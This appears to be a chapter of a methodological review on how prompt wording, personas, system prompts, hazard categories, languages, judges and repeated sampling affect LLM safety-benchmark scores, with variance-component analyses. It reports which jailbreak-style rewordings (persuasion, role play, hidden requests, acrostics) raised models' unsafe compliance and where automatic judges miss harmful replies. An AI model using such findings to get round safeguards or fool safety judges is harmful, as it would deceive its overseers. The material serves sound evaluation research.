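Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, provided the broadest early evidence. Their benchmark has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories, all written as commands. They reworded every request in 20 ways and tested the results on eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They measured compliance, the share of responses that give substantial help with the request, which is close to an unsafe rate but says nothing about how harmful the help is. Five of the 20 rewordings are translations. The other 15 changed compliance as follows, in percentage points:

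| Rewording | Average change | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Question instead of command | −4 | −13 to +2 |
| Slang | +1 | −11 to +12 |
| Misspellings | +3 | −2 to +12 |
| Uncommon dialects | +5 | −4 to +14 |
| Role play | +11 | −4 to +30 |
| Technical terms | +14 | +8 to +19 |
| Five persuasion techniques | about +38 | 0 to +67 |
| Four codes and ciphers | about −33 | −68 to +16 |

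Technical terms raised compliance in every model, so their average shift is a fair summary. The average shift for slang is misleading because slang raised GPT-4o's compliance from 30% to 42% but lowered Mistral 7B's from 67% to 56%. Switching from probabilities to log-odds can remove some interactions, but not this one, because the two models moved in opposite directions.

The codes and ciphers lowered compliance mostly because the models couldn't read them. GPT-4o could read two of them, and with those its compliance rose by 12 and 16 points. Including ciphers in a test would make weak models look safer for a reason unrelated to safety training.

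Each of the eight models has a score for the original wording and for each of the six writing styles, which range from questions to technical terms. The variance components correspond to standard deviations of 21 points for models, 5.6 for the average shift between wordings and 7.2 for the interaction between model and wording. The interaction is more than twice as large as in the data of Zhou and colleagues, but it distorts the ranking less because these models differ so much, with compliance on the original wording ranging from 16% to 68%. The generalizability coefficient for a single wording is therefore 0.89. A buyer choosing between models with similar unsafe rates faces a situation closer to the one Zhou and colleagues studied, where a single wording gives an unreliable ranking.

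Persuasion changes even this wide ranking. GPT-4o ranked in the safer half of the eight models on the plain wording, but it complied with 90% of requests, the most of any model, when the user supported them with a logical argument.

Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) found in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* that even small changes to a prompt significantly altered the success rate of attacks on seven open models. Statistical significance shows that these changes have an effect, but not how much of the variance they explain.

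### Newer models

Most of the models above date from 2025 or earlier, and the clearest evidence on newer ones comes from tests of other abilities. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) ranked eleven models by how well they followed instructions worded in several ways. One change of wording reversed the order of 24.1% of the pairs of models and moved Claude Opus 4.8 from first place to fifth. Wording therefore still affects newer models, although a model may be more consistent about refusing harm than about following detailed instructions.

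*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports a full generalizability analysis of probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It crossed models with test items and with 36 wrappers, the text placed around each item. Differences between models made up 0.8% of the variance. The generalizability coefficient was 0.018 with one wrapper. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.54. The wrapper-by-model interaction was 13 times as large as the item-by-model interaction, so a tester would gain almost nothing from extra items. The pattern is probably less extreme for unsafe rates, since the results above show much larger differences between models.

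### What RefusalBench's 2.2% means

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) report that prompt identity accounts for only 2.2% of the variance in refusals, which seems to show that prompts hardly matter. In May 2026, they sent 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20, five times each.

Prompt identity includes the subject, the task and the level of risk, so the figure is not an estimate of the effect of wording. The prompts come in groups of three that set the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous organism, and a protein that is a toxin or comes from one of the most tightly controlled organisms.

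It is also unclear how Weidener and colleagues calculated the 2.2%, because they give no formula for it. They put the variance between prompts at 0.405 on the log-odds scale, which is 11% of the total under the latent-scale formula. For 0.405 to be 2.2% of the total, the total would have to be about 18, but the components of their fuller statistical model, which also includes differences between models, add up to less than 7.

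Models refused 20.0% of the time for harmless proteins, 33.6% for the middle group and 41.8% for the riskiest. These differences alone account for about 3.7% of the variance in the refuse-or-not labels. Prompt identity must explain at least that much, because each prompt has a fixed risk level. If the 2.2% is a share of the variance in the labels, it must be the share that prompts explain after the regression has accounted for risk.

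That reading is plausible. A rough calculation from the 0.405 puts the share of label variance between 1% and 3.5%, depending on whether the calculation allows for differences between individual models. The share is small because most of the models refuse nearly always or nearly never, and a moderate shift in log-odds hardly changes such rates. Anyone using the figure to plan a test should recalculate it from the public data.

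The fuller model gives a variance of 2.70 between AI models and 0.85 between prompts, or 39% and 12% of the total variance on the latent scale. It has no term for the interaction between AI model and prompt, which is clearly present. DeepSeek R1's refusals were negatively correlated with those of all four Claude models, so it tended to refuse prompts that they answered.

### Instructions the user never sees

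Weidener and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before the user writes anything. They tested five models on 36 of the prompts. Removing the system prompt, giving the model a researcher's role or vouching for the user changed each model's refusal rate by at most 15 percentage points. An instruction to refuse when in doubt raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from under 1% to 87%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's stayed at 81%. This instruction changes the model's policy, not just the wording, so a tester should treat it as a fixed condition.

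A judging error nearly reversed one of the results. DeepSeek R1 at first appeared to refuse 93% of prompts with no system prompt and only 77% when told to refuse in doubtful cases. One judge had been labelling long, substantive answers as non-responses, and R1's answers were longest with no system prompt. Without that label, R1 refused 15% of prompts with no system prompt and 31% when told to refuse in doubtful cases. A G study that varies wording but uses one judge would count such an error as an effect of wording. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) similarly found that rewording the judge's instructions could move a model's harmful rate by 24 points.

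*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) measures a model's general willingness to refuse separately from its ability to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones. A refusal rate combines the two. All 13 models were more willing to refuse under system prompts that favoured refusing than under prompts that favoured answering. The prompts had a smaller effect on how well models distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones, and that effect differed between models.

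### Personas the model speaks for

Researchers use "persona" to mean a character the model has to play, an identity the user states, or an identity the user's style implies. A result for one of these is weak evidence about the others.

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how a certain person, such as a Black person or a Muslim person, would label a text. They used 15 personas, nine templates and three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive it is. All three tasks were harmless, so every refusal was a false refusal.

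For yes-or-no outcomes, their measure of importance reflects how much the refusal rate changes between levels of a factor. By this measure, the model ranked first, followed by the task, the persona and the template. The models ranged from Llama 2 13B, which refused 87% of the offensiveness questions, to Qwen2.5 32B, which refused none. Without the two Llama 2 models, which date from 2023, the model factor's lead would be much smaller.

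A regression on the log-odds of refusing estimates the effects of persona, task and template. Compared with an atheist persona, the Black persona had a coefficient of 2.62, which multiplies the odds of refusal by about 14. The White persona had a coefficient of 2.18 and the Muslim persona 1.31, while the man and woman personas were close to zero. The offensiveness task had a coefficient of 4.16 compared with the sentence task. The other eight templates had coefficients from −0.46 to −1.97 compared with the first.

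Wording thus ranked last of the four factors, but an effect of −1.97 still cuts the odds of refusal to a seventh. Much of that effect comes from the answer format, since some templates let the model answer freely and others allowed only a label. Within the stricter formats, the three phrasings differed by at most 0.5, a factor of about 1.6 in the odds. When the model could answer freely, they differed by up to 1.64, a factor of 5. AILuminate's prompts also let the model answer freely, so the larger figure is probably more relevant.

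The regression adds up separate effects, so it misses the interaction between persona and model. The Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models refused most for the Black and White personas, while Qwen1.5 32B refused most for the non-binary and transgender ones, so no average persona effect describes both. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) likewise found that assigning traits to three open models could make them refuse fewer harmful requests or more harmless ones, depending on the trait.

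### Stated and implied users

*SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) varied the user's personality without stating it. A language model played users with 32 personalities, each a combination of high or low levels of five traits, in conversations of up to seven turns with seven models, including GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. At least one harmful turn occurred in 7.5% of conversations with extraverted users and 5.9% of those with introverted users. Conscientiousness and openness made similar differences, and agreeableness and neuroticism made almost none. Refusals were 2.3 points higher for extraverted users and 2.3 points lower for open-minded ones.

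These differences are small and uncertain. The standard error of a trait's effect on the harmful share would be about 0.6 points even if all 6,300 conversations were independent, which they are not, because all seven models received the same 900 requests. Each request also had only one personality, so part of every difference between personalities comes from the requests. The personality with all five traits high had a harmful share of 13.3%, twice the average, but that figure is based on roughly 28 requests. The trait figures also pool the seven models, which could hide effects that differ between models, as the average for slang did.

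Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared stated and implied identity in one experiment. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B for short completions of 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user said he was a Black, Singaporean or White man, and in others the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English. Refusals rose when the user said he was Black and fell close to zero when the instruction was in either dialect.

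A test that uses only stated identities would thus misjudge how the two models treat people who simply write in their dialect. But Haq and Saldías wrote only one instruction for each dialect, so they can't separate the effect of the dialect from the effect of that particular sentence. "Yo" at the start of a prompt might have the same effect without any other feature of the dialect. Testers could estimate both effects by writing several instructions per dialect.

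Their logistic model also shows that such effects are concentrated in a few prompts. The variance between prompts was 100.4 on the log-odds scale, a standard deviation of about 10. With values that large, nearly every prompt is either never refused or always refused, and changing the persona alters the outcome only for the few in between.

AILuminate's knowledgeable persona combines a stated identity with a cover story. The nearest equivalent in SORRY-Bench is misrepresentation, one of the five persuasion techniques, which raised compliance by 22 to 66 points in the eight older models. In RefusalBench, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the user was a credentialed researcher instead raised its refusals on harmless proteins from 42% to 62%. The two tests differ in subject and in who makes the claim, but they give no reason to expect a persona to have the same effect on every model.

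## How much do hazard category and language change the score?

A seed request's hazard category and a prompt's language can each raise or lower the unsafe rate of all models, or affect some models more than others.

The category main effect, σ²(h), measures how much scores shift between hazard categories for all models alike, and the model-by-category component, σ²(ph), measures how much that shift differs between models. Only σ²(ph) justifies separate category scores for comparing models. Without it, every category would rank the models in the same order, and each category score would be a less precise version of the overall score. The main effect still matters to someone who needs an actual rate rather than a comparison between models.

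### Eleven models in eleven categories

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, published rates from which we can estimate both components. They sent 3,489 prompts in English and Chinese to 11 open models. For each prompt, a language model wrote a checklist of specific harms and exemptions, and the judge, Tencent's Hy3, applied it. Hy3 agreed with human labels on 95% of 236 responses when it used the checklists and on 87% when it had only a generic instruction. These are some of the unsafe rates, in percent:

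| Category | Average of 11 models | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 15.3 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 20.8 | 30.9 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 15.5 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 30.9 |
| Sexual content | 22.1 | 5.3 | 17.9 | 31.5 | 47.5 |
| Manipulation | 26.5 | 12.5 | 17.9 | 38.8 | 58.8 |
| Intellectual property | 28.3 | 14.0 | 8.6 | 39.0 | 48.5 |

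The standard deviations estimated from the mean squares of all 121 rates are 11.6 percentage points for models, 4.5 for categories and 4.4 for the interaction. Chance in the choice of prompts accounts for at most about 40% of the interaction variance, so the standard deviation of the true interaction is at least 3.4 points. Some of the interaction comes from the percentage scale, because a model with an average rate of 8% has little room to do better in an easy category.

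The models mostly keep the same order across hazard categories. The two Llama models are the worst in all 11 categories, and a ranking from a single category has a generalizability coefficient of 0.88. But some models' ranks change a lot. GPT-OSS-120B is the safest of the 11 models on privacy, child safety and intellectual property, but fifth on sexual content and sixth on manipulation. Gemma 4 31B is fourth on weapons of mass destruction and ninth on manipulation. It gave unsafe responses to 6.4% of the weapons prompts, which is 14 points below what its overall level and the category's difficulty would predict. With more than 200 prompts, that gap is too large to be chance. The overall score would mislead a buyer who cares mainly about weapons, because it ranks Gemma as less safe than Kimi-K2.6, which gave unsafe responses to 16.1% of the weapons prompts.

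Li and colleagues also argue that models with nearly equal overall rates have markedly different profiles. Their most striking example is radiological and nuclear harm, a subcategory where three such models range from 11.6% to 26.0%. This is the widest gap among 34 subcategories, and the percentages imply only about 50 prompts, so the difference has a standard error of about 8 points. Among the four models with overall rates between 18.6% and 20.9%, the interaction between model and the 11 main categories is no larger than chance alone could produce. The category scores are informative about GPT-OSS and Gemma, but they don't show that these four models fail in different categories.

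The category averages also depend on the benchmark's mix of prompts. One part of the test contains direct requests and standard jailbreak templates. The other hides a harmful request inside an elaborate writing task, which raised the models' unsafe rates by a factor of 1.9 to 8.4. On the first part, the average unsafe rate is 8% for privacy and 21% for manipulation. On the second, it is 48% for privacy and 46% for manipulation, although the manipulation figure rests on only 17 prompts. Manipulation therefore has the higher unsafe rate only on the first part. The hidden requests make up 36% of the privacy prompts and 21% of the manipulation prompts, which narrows the gap between the two published averages.

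### How many kinds of safety do benchmarks measure?

If models rank in mostly the same order across hazards, a dozen category scores may provide far fewer than a dozen separate facts about each model. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying traits that would account for the correlations among many scores.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, carried out the largest such analysis. They collected responses from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. Item response theory, a branch of psychometrics, assumes that the probability of a safe response depends on the model's ability θ, the question's difficulty b and its discrimination a, which is how sharply it separates able models from less able ones:

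P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The researchers estimated one ability per model for each benchmark, then analysed the eight abilities of the 134 models with a valid score on every question.

The researchers chose three factors, which explained 77% of the variance between abilities, compared with 47% for one factor and 69% for two. The factor they call refusal strictness links three benchmarks of harmful requests, and a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful loads on it in the opposite direction. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two of the harmful-request benchmarks, correlate at 0.89. Models that do well on them tend to refuse too many harmless requests (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). A second factor, truthfulness, is nearly independent of refusal strictness.

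The case for the remaining factor, contextual harm, is weaker. Some of the statistical criteria favour two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot cleanly decide between two and three. The factor rests on only two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC. These are also the only two of the eight scored by matching strings of text, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

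The study suggests that most of the twelve category scores in a taxonomy like AILuminate's would reflect one general tendency to refuse. The study's benchmarks differ far more than hazard categories do, since they include truthfulness and excessive refusal, yet they give only two or three factors. More categories than that can still be worth reporting, because a factor captures only variation that several scores share. If a model is unusually good or bad in one category alone, as Gemma is on weapons, that variation does not form a factor, although a buyer may care about it most.

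The study also can't show how the categories inside one benchmark relate to each other, because it gives each model a single ability score per benchmark. For SORRY-Bench, that score combines all 44 categories.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) analyzed the factors within individual benchmarks. In MultiJail, which has 315 requests in 18 harm categories, the largest factor was 7.4 times as strong as the next. In XSafety, which has 14 categories, it was 3.3 times as strong, just above the conventional threshold of 3 for treating a test as measuring one thing. These ratios come from 61 and 53 model configurations, respectively, but many are the same model with different randomness settings. The 61 include only 16 distinct models, so the evidence for a single factor is weaker than the number of configurations suggests.

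### What a gap between languages can mean

If a model's unsafe rate is higher in Swahili than in English, the cause may be the model, the translation or the judge. A benchmark with one translation of each prompt per language and one automatic judge cannot separate these causes.

Judge errors can create a gap between languages or even reverse one. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 10% of requests in both English and Swahili, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses in both. If the judge catches 95% of unsafe responses in English but 70% in Swahili, the measured unsafe rates are 11.3% in English and 8.8% in Swahili, so the model appears safer in Swahili.

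Many benchmarks cross language with hazard. *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced the first, XSafety, which covers 14 safety scenarios in ten languages. *BabelSafe* (2026) lists later ones, including PolyGuardPrompts, which covers 14 hazard categories in 17 languages. LinguaSafe covers 12 languages and mixes translated, culturally adapted and natively written prompts, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the native prompts have no matched counterparts in other languages. AILuminate also has a French version. None of these benchmarks appears to report variance components for language, so we have to calculate those components from published tables.

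### Variance components from M-ALERT

Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Lost in Translation*, built M-ALERT, which has 15,000 prompts in 32 categories, each in five languages. They used several machine translation systems and kept the best output for each prompt. LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier, judged the responses. These are the unsafe rates, in percent, of four models from 2024 and 2025:

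| Model | German | English | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.6 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Mistral Small | 4.3 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| QwQ 32B | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The language component is slightly negative, which means no language is consistently more dangerous than the others. The standard deviation is 1.1 points for models and 1.0 for the interaction between model and language. The benchmark is too large for chance to contribute much to either. A ranking of these models has a generalizability coefficient of 0.56 when it is based on one language and 0.86 when it is based on the average over all five. These coefficients are close to those for one and five wordings in Zhou and colleagues' data, so changing the language can alter a ranking of similarly safe models about as much as changing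 the wording.

A fifth model in the same table, Aya 23 8B, responded unsafely about a third of the time in every language. Including it raises the standard deviation for models to 14 points and makes the ranking look almost perfectly reliable, but the language component stays at zero. Five European languages are a narrow sample, and the component would probably be larger if the benchmark included languages the models have had little training in.

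Much of the interaction comes from one hazard category. On propaganda requests, Llama 3.1 8B responded unsafely 45% of the time in English and between 2% and 7% of the time in the other four languages. M-ALERT's overall rate is the plain average of the 32 category rates, so this category accounts for 1.4 of the 2.8 points in the model's English score. The model may be more willing to write propaganda in English, the translations may have softened the requests, or LlamaGuard may be worse at recognising propaganda in other languages. The published data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

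### How well judges read other languages

The best evidence on judges comes from a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and other government bodies. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages on five kinds of harm. AILuminate supplied 400 of the prompts. Native speakers checked the translations, and people labelled the responses in each language.

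By the human labels, both models were slightly safer in English than in most other languages, and every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English. The automatic judge disagreed with the human labels on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages it disagreed on 5% or less. The judge's errors in Japanese and Telugu are therefore as large as the differences between languages being measured. The judge's most common error was passing a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. This error makes a model look safer than it is, especially in languages where the judge makes it more often.

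Other studies find smaller differences. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of models that read images and text, GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 95.8% of responses in English and 92.7% in Arabic, with overlapping confidence intervals. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark of South Asian languages, GPT-4o's chance-corrected agreement with human labels was only about 0.64. Judges don't always do best in English. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 safety classifiers on model responses, and 17 scored higher in Chinese than in English. But the Chinese and English prompts were different requests, and the score (F1) depends on how many responses are unsafe, so the gap may be due more to the samples than to the classifiers.

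*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) measured how much language affects the scores of reward models, which give responses a number instead of a safe-or-unsafe label. On safety items in 23 languages, language alone explained 2% to 9% of the variance in scores, depending on the reward model. Like eta-squared, these shares include chance variation, which would contribute about 1% even if language made no difference.

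Responses that can't be classified as safe or unsafe also complicate comparisons between languages. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports how GPT-4o labelled Llama 3 8B's responses to the MultiJail prompts. GPT-4o marked no English responses invalid, but it labelled 88 Swahili responses safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. The Swahili unsafe rate is 59% if the tester drops the invalid responses and 41% if they count as not unsafe. Either rule is defensible, since a garbled response does no harm but also gives no evidence about the model's safeguards. A benchmark that compares languages therefore has to state which rule it uses.

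Human labels are more reliable in some languages than in others. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), native speakers labelled 100 responses per language, and their agreement (where 1 is perfect) was 0.86 in English but 0.70 in Bengali. In the joint exercise, each institute labelled between one and three languages, so differences in scores between languages may partly reflect differences between labellers. Canada's institute labelled the Cantonese responses with Cantonese speakers in Canada in mind, and found that one prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright infringement because the poem is out of copyright there.

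### Models that are less safe in English

Researchers used to expect safeguards to be weakest in languages with little training data. Zhang and colleagues found that this depends on the model. They sent the MultiJail requests in ten languages to models from five companies, ten times per prompt, and collected 1.9 million responses. They then extended the item response formula with terms for language:

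P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

α is the discrimination, θ the model's general safety and β the difficulty of the request. The other terms correspond to components of a G study that crosses models, requests and languages. γ is the main effect of language, δ the interaction between model and language, and τ the interaction between request and language.

The GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest unsafe rate in English, including all 16 from the Grok family and all four from DeepSeek. The Grok models responded unsafely to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers read 300 pairs of responses and found detailed help in English and short refusals in the other language, which suggests that the gap isn't due to a more lenient judge in Bengali. Misunderstood requests explain little of the gap, since they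 were evident in only 2.2% of Grok's responses. This pattern also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, a different set of prompts.

Translation quality explains only about 1% of the variance in τ, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is a minor factor. The 1% figure supports their conclusion only in part, because they compared requests within each language. If all the Javanese translations were somewhat worse than the Thai ones, the difference would be in γ and not in τ. Individual mistakes did matter. In one translation, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", and native speakers rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible.

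A model's general command of a language is another possible cause. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models on prompts tied to particular countries. Attacks succeeded least often in English (34.5%) and most often in Arabic (57.0%). Across the 100 combinations of model and language, better scores on a knowledge test went with fewer successful attacks (correlation −0.47). After the researchers removed the average of each model and each language, the correlation shrank to −0.03. So a model that is unusually good at a language for its general level is no safer in that language.

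### Designs that separate the causes

Some studies change the language and the content of a request separately. For *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) had Korean speakers prepare four versions of each of 670 requests about national security and public safety, in English or Korean and with American or South Korean places and institutions. If only the language matters, switching from English to Korean will change the score in the same way whichever country the request mentions.

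Models gave less harmful output in Korean than in English. Moving the scene to South Korea strengthened this effect in some models and weakened it in others, which is a three-way interaction between model, language and setting. The original requests used tricks such as role play. When the researchers removed the tricks, the closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but the open models were less safe. A score based only on requests with tricks would therefore have wrongly suggested that the open models were also safer in Korean on plain requests.

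Prompts written in the target language are necessary because some risks have no English original to translate. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 538 Chinese queries for *Who Judges the Judges?* and transformed them in 21 ways, for instance by hiding the request in an acrostic. Four Chinese models responded unsafely to 1–3% of the plain queries and 12–30% of the transformed ones. The acrostics also made all seven automatic judges miss more of the unsafe responses. A translated English benchmark would contain few such prompts.

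A full design would need matched translations, native prompts and human labels. For example, English speakers could write 200 requests and Korean speakers another 200, and two translators could independently put each request into the other language. Score differences between the two translations of a request would show how much translation matters. Comparing the Korean-written requests with the English-written ones would show what a translated benchmark leaves out. Bilingual people would also label a sample of responses in both languages, and comparing their labels with the automatic judge's would show the judge's bias in each language. Any score gap between the languages that remains after correcting for that bias is much more likely to come from the model's own behaviour.

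None of the studies above does all of this. The joint exercise had human labels in every language, but only one translation of each prompt and different labellers for different languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* separated language from setting but relied on automatic judges. Even the full design has a limit, because an accurate translation can change how threatening a request sounds. Native speakers examined 30 prompts from Zhang and colleagues' data that had perfect translations but unusually large language effects. In 12, they found a concept foreign to the culture or a change in how the request came across.

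## Does repeating the same prompt help?

In the worked example, sampling noise made up most of the variance of a single response. Testers can reduce this noise by sending each prompt several times, but each repeat costs money that could have paid for another prompt.

### Where the noise comes from

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software picks one. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. The random seed, a number that starts the random number generator, determines which tokens the software happens to pick. An early pick can determine the safety label, because a response that opens with "Sure" usually continues differently from one that opens with "Sorry".

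At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so identical prompts should get identical responses, but often they don't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem mainly to how busy the server is. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds as it adds, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which token is most likely. The company sent one question to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. After it made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 matched. In a separate speed test, the modified software took about 60% longer.

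Repeating a prompt can change the text of the response without changing the verdict. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated refusal tests at temperature 0 and found that 12% to 58% of responses were identical, but only 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed. Those changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out in the average.

The amount of noise depends on the prompt. If a model responds unsafely to a prompt with probability q, the variance of one response is q(1 − q). That is 0.25 when q is 50%, 0.09 when q is 10%, 0.02 when q is 2%, and zero when the model always or never responds unsafely. Two responses to the same prompt would get different labels half the time when q is 50%, and 4% of the time when q is 2%. Most of the noise in a category score therefore comes from the few prompts where q is well away from 0 and 1.

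### How often one response misleads

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, first released in December 2025, measured this inconsistency in four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model received each of 876 harmful prompts from two older benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

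Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts got more than one label across the 20 responses. The average across models was 25%. With only two labels, it falls to 18% if partial compliance counts as unsafe and to 11% if it counts as safe. For Llama, the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds rose from 5% at temperature 0 to 24% at temperature 1.0.

Labels varied across repeats of the same prompt mainly in certain subjects. On the 112 prompts about copyright, the most common label covered an average of 57% of a prompt's responses, compared with 99% on the 15 prompts about self-harm.

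Larsen also measured how often a few responses gave the same majority label as all 20. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response matched the majority label 92.5% of the time, three matched 95.1% of the time, and ten matched 97.8% of the time. These figures mix temperatures, which a benchmark normally would not do. When Larsen fixed the temperature and used the majority of five seeds as the reference, one response matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. All of these figures slightly overestimate agreement with a fresh set of responses, because the reference majority includes the responses being compared with it.

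Some of the variation comes from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still gave mixed labels on 9 of them. For Llama, this happened on only 1 of 643 such prompts. A tester who repeats prompts but collects one verdict per response will count the judge's inconsistency as the model's.

### Ninety prompts, a hundred times each

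Engineers stress electronic parts with heat and high voltage so that weak ones fail sooner. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applied this idea to safety tests, using repetition and higher temperatures as the stress. The study sent 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, to GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. A conventional test collected three responses per prompt at temperature 0. The stress test collected 100 per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. GPT-4o-mini judged all the responses.

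In the conventional test, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS scored 0.989. In the stress test at temperature 0, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time, about 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS (7.8%). Broadwater concludes that collecting only a few responses per prompt can hide large differences between models.

The definition of failure explains part of the contrast. It included incoherent text and replies that gave no harmful help but didn't explicitly refuse. Most of Gemma's failures were these non-refusals (14.1% of its responses), while most of GPT-OSS's were incoherent (6.1%). Openly harmful replies made up 5.4% of Gemma's responses and 1.3% of GPT-OSS's.

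Depth can't explain the rest, because repetition makes an average more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. The conventional test gave a full point for a safe response and half a point for a missing refusal. Applying that rule to the label rates from the stress test gives Gemma about 0.88, ten points below its reported 0.978. With 90 prompts and three responses each, the standard error would be less than two points. GPT-OSS shows a similar gap, 0.92 against 0.989. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the scoring, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that shallow tests overstate safety.

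Broadwater also found that the share of prompts with no failures was lower for every model in the stress test. This is expected, because a prompt with a 2% failure rate has a 94% chance of producing no failures in three responses but only a 13% chance in 100.

### Repeats answer a different question

Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, and Broadwater finds that estimates settle after 20 to 50. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls adding questions the simplest way to make a score more precise. Their advice doesn't conflict, because the three have different aims.

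Larsen asks how a model responds to one particular prompt, and only repeating that prompt can make the estimate more precise. Testers also need repeats to find rare failures. If a prompt gets an unsafe response 2% of the time, it takes about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Rare failures matter because users can retry too. In Larsen's data, 454 combinations of model and prompt produced full compliance at least once, and for half of those, the expected number of attempts a user would need was two or fewer.

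Testers who want to classify every prompt can save money by choosing which prompts to repeat. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends each new attempt to the prompt whose classification is most in doubt. When counting the tasks that an AI agent completes reliably, the method needed 43% to 44% fewer attempts than repeating every task equally. In a test of GPT-4o-mini on 100 harmful prompts, it needed just as many attempts as equal repetition to count the prompts refused more than 95% of the time, because nearly every prompt took many attempts to confirm. With a threshold of 80% or lower, it needed 54% to 84% fewer.

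A category average is different, because errors on individual prompts cancel. Suppose a model responds unsafely 30% of the time to each of 100 prompts. The majority label for every prompt is "safe", so by Larsen's measure a single response is wrong 30% of the time. Yet the average of 100 single responses will be close to the true unsafe rate of 30%. If a tester took a majority vote on each prompt, the average would move toward 0% as the number of repeats grew. Testers should therefore average the repeats without taking a vote. If some prompts have more repeats than others, the tester should average within each prompt first, so that each prompt has equal weight.

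Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove noise. Suppose the unsafe rates of the prompts are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at temperature 1, and that at temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier response. The variance between prompts then rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance for one response per prompt at temperature 1. The total is therefore no lower, and the tester can no longer reduce it by repeating prompts. The average may also shift. If the rates are spread evenly from 0 to two thirds, the true average is 33%, but the measured average at temperature 0 will be 25%.

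### The best number of repeats

Suppose a tester sends n prompts to one model and collects r responses to each. Let P be the variance between the prompts' unsafe rates and E the sampling noise of one response. The average for one prompt varies by P + E/r, and averaging over n prompts divides this by n:

variance = (P + E/r)/n

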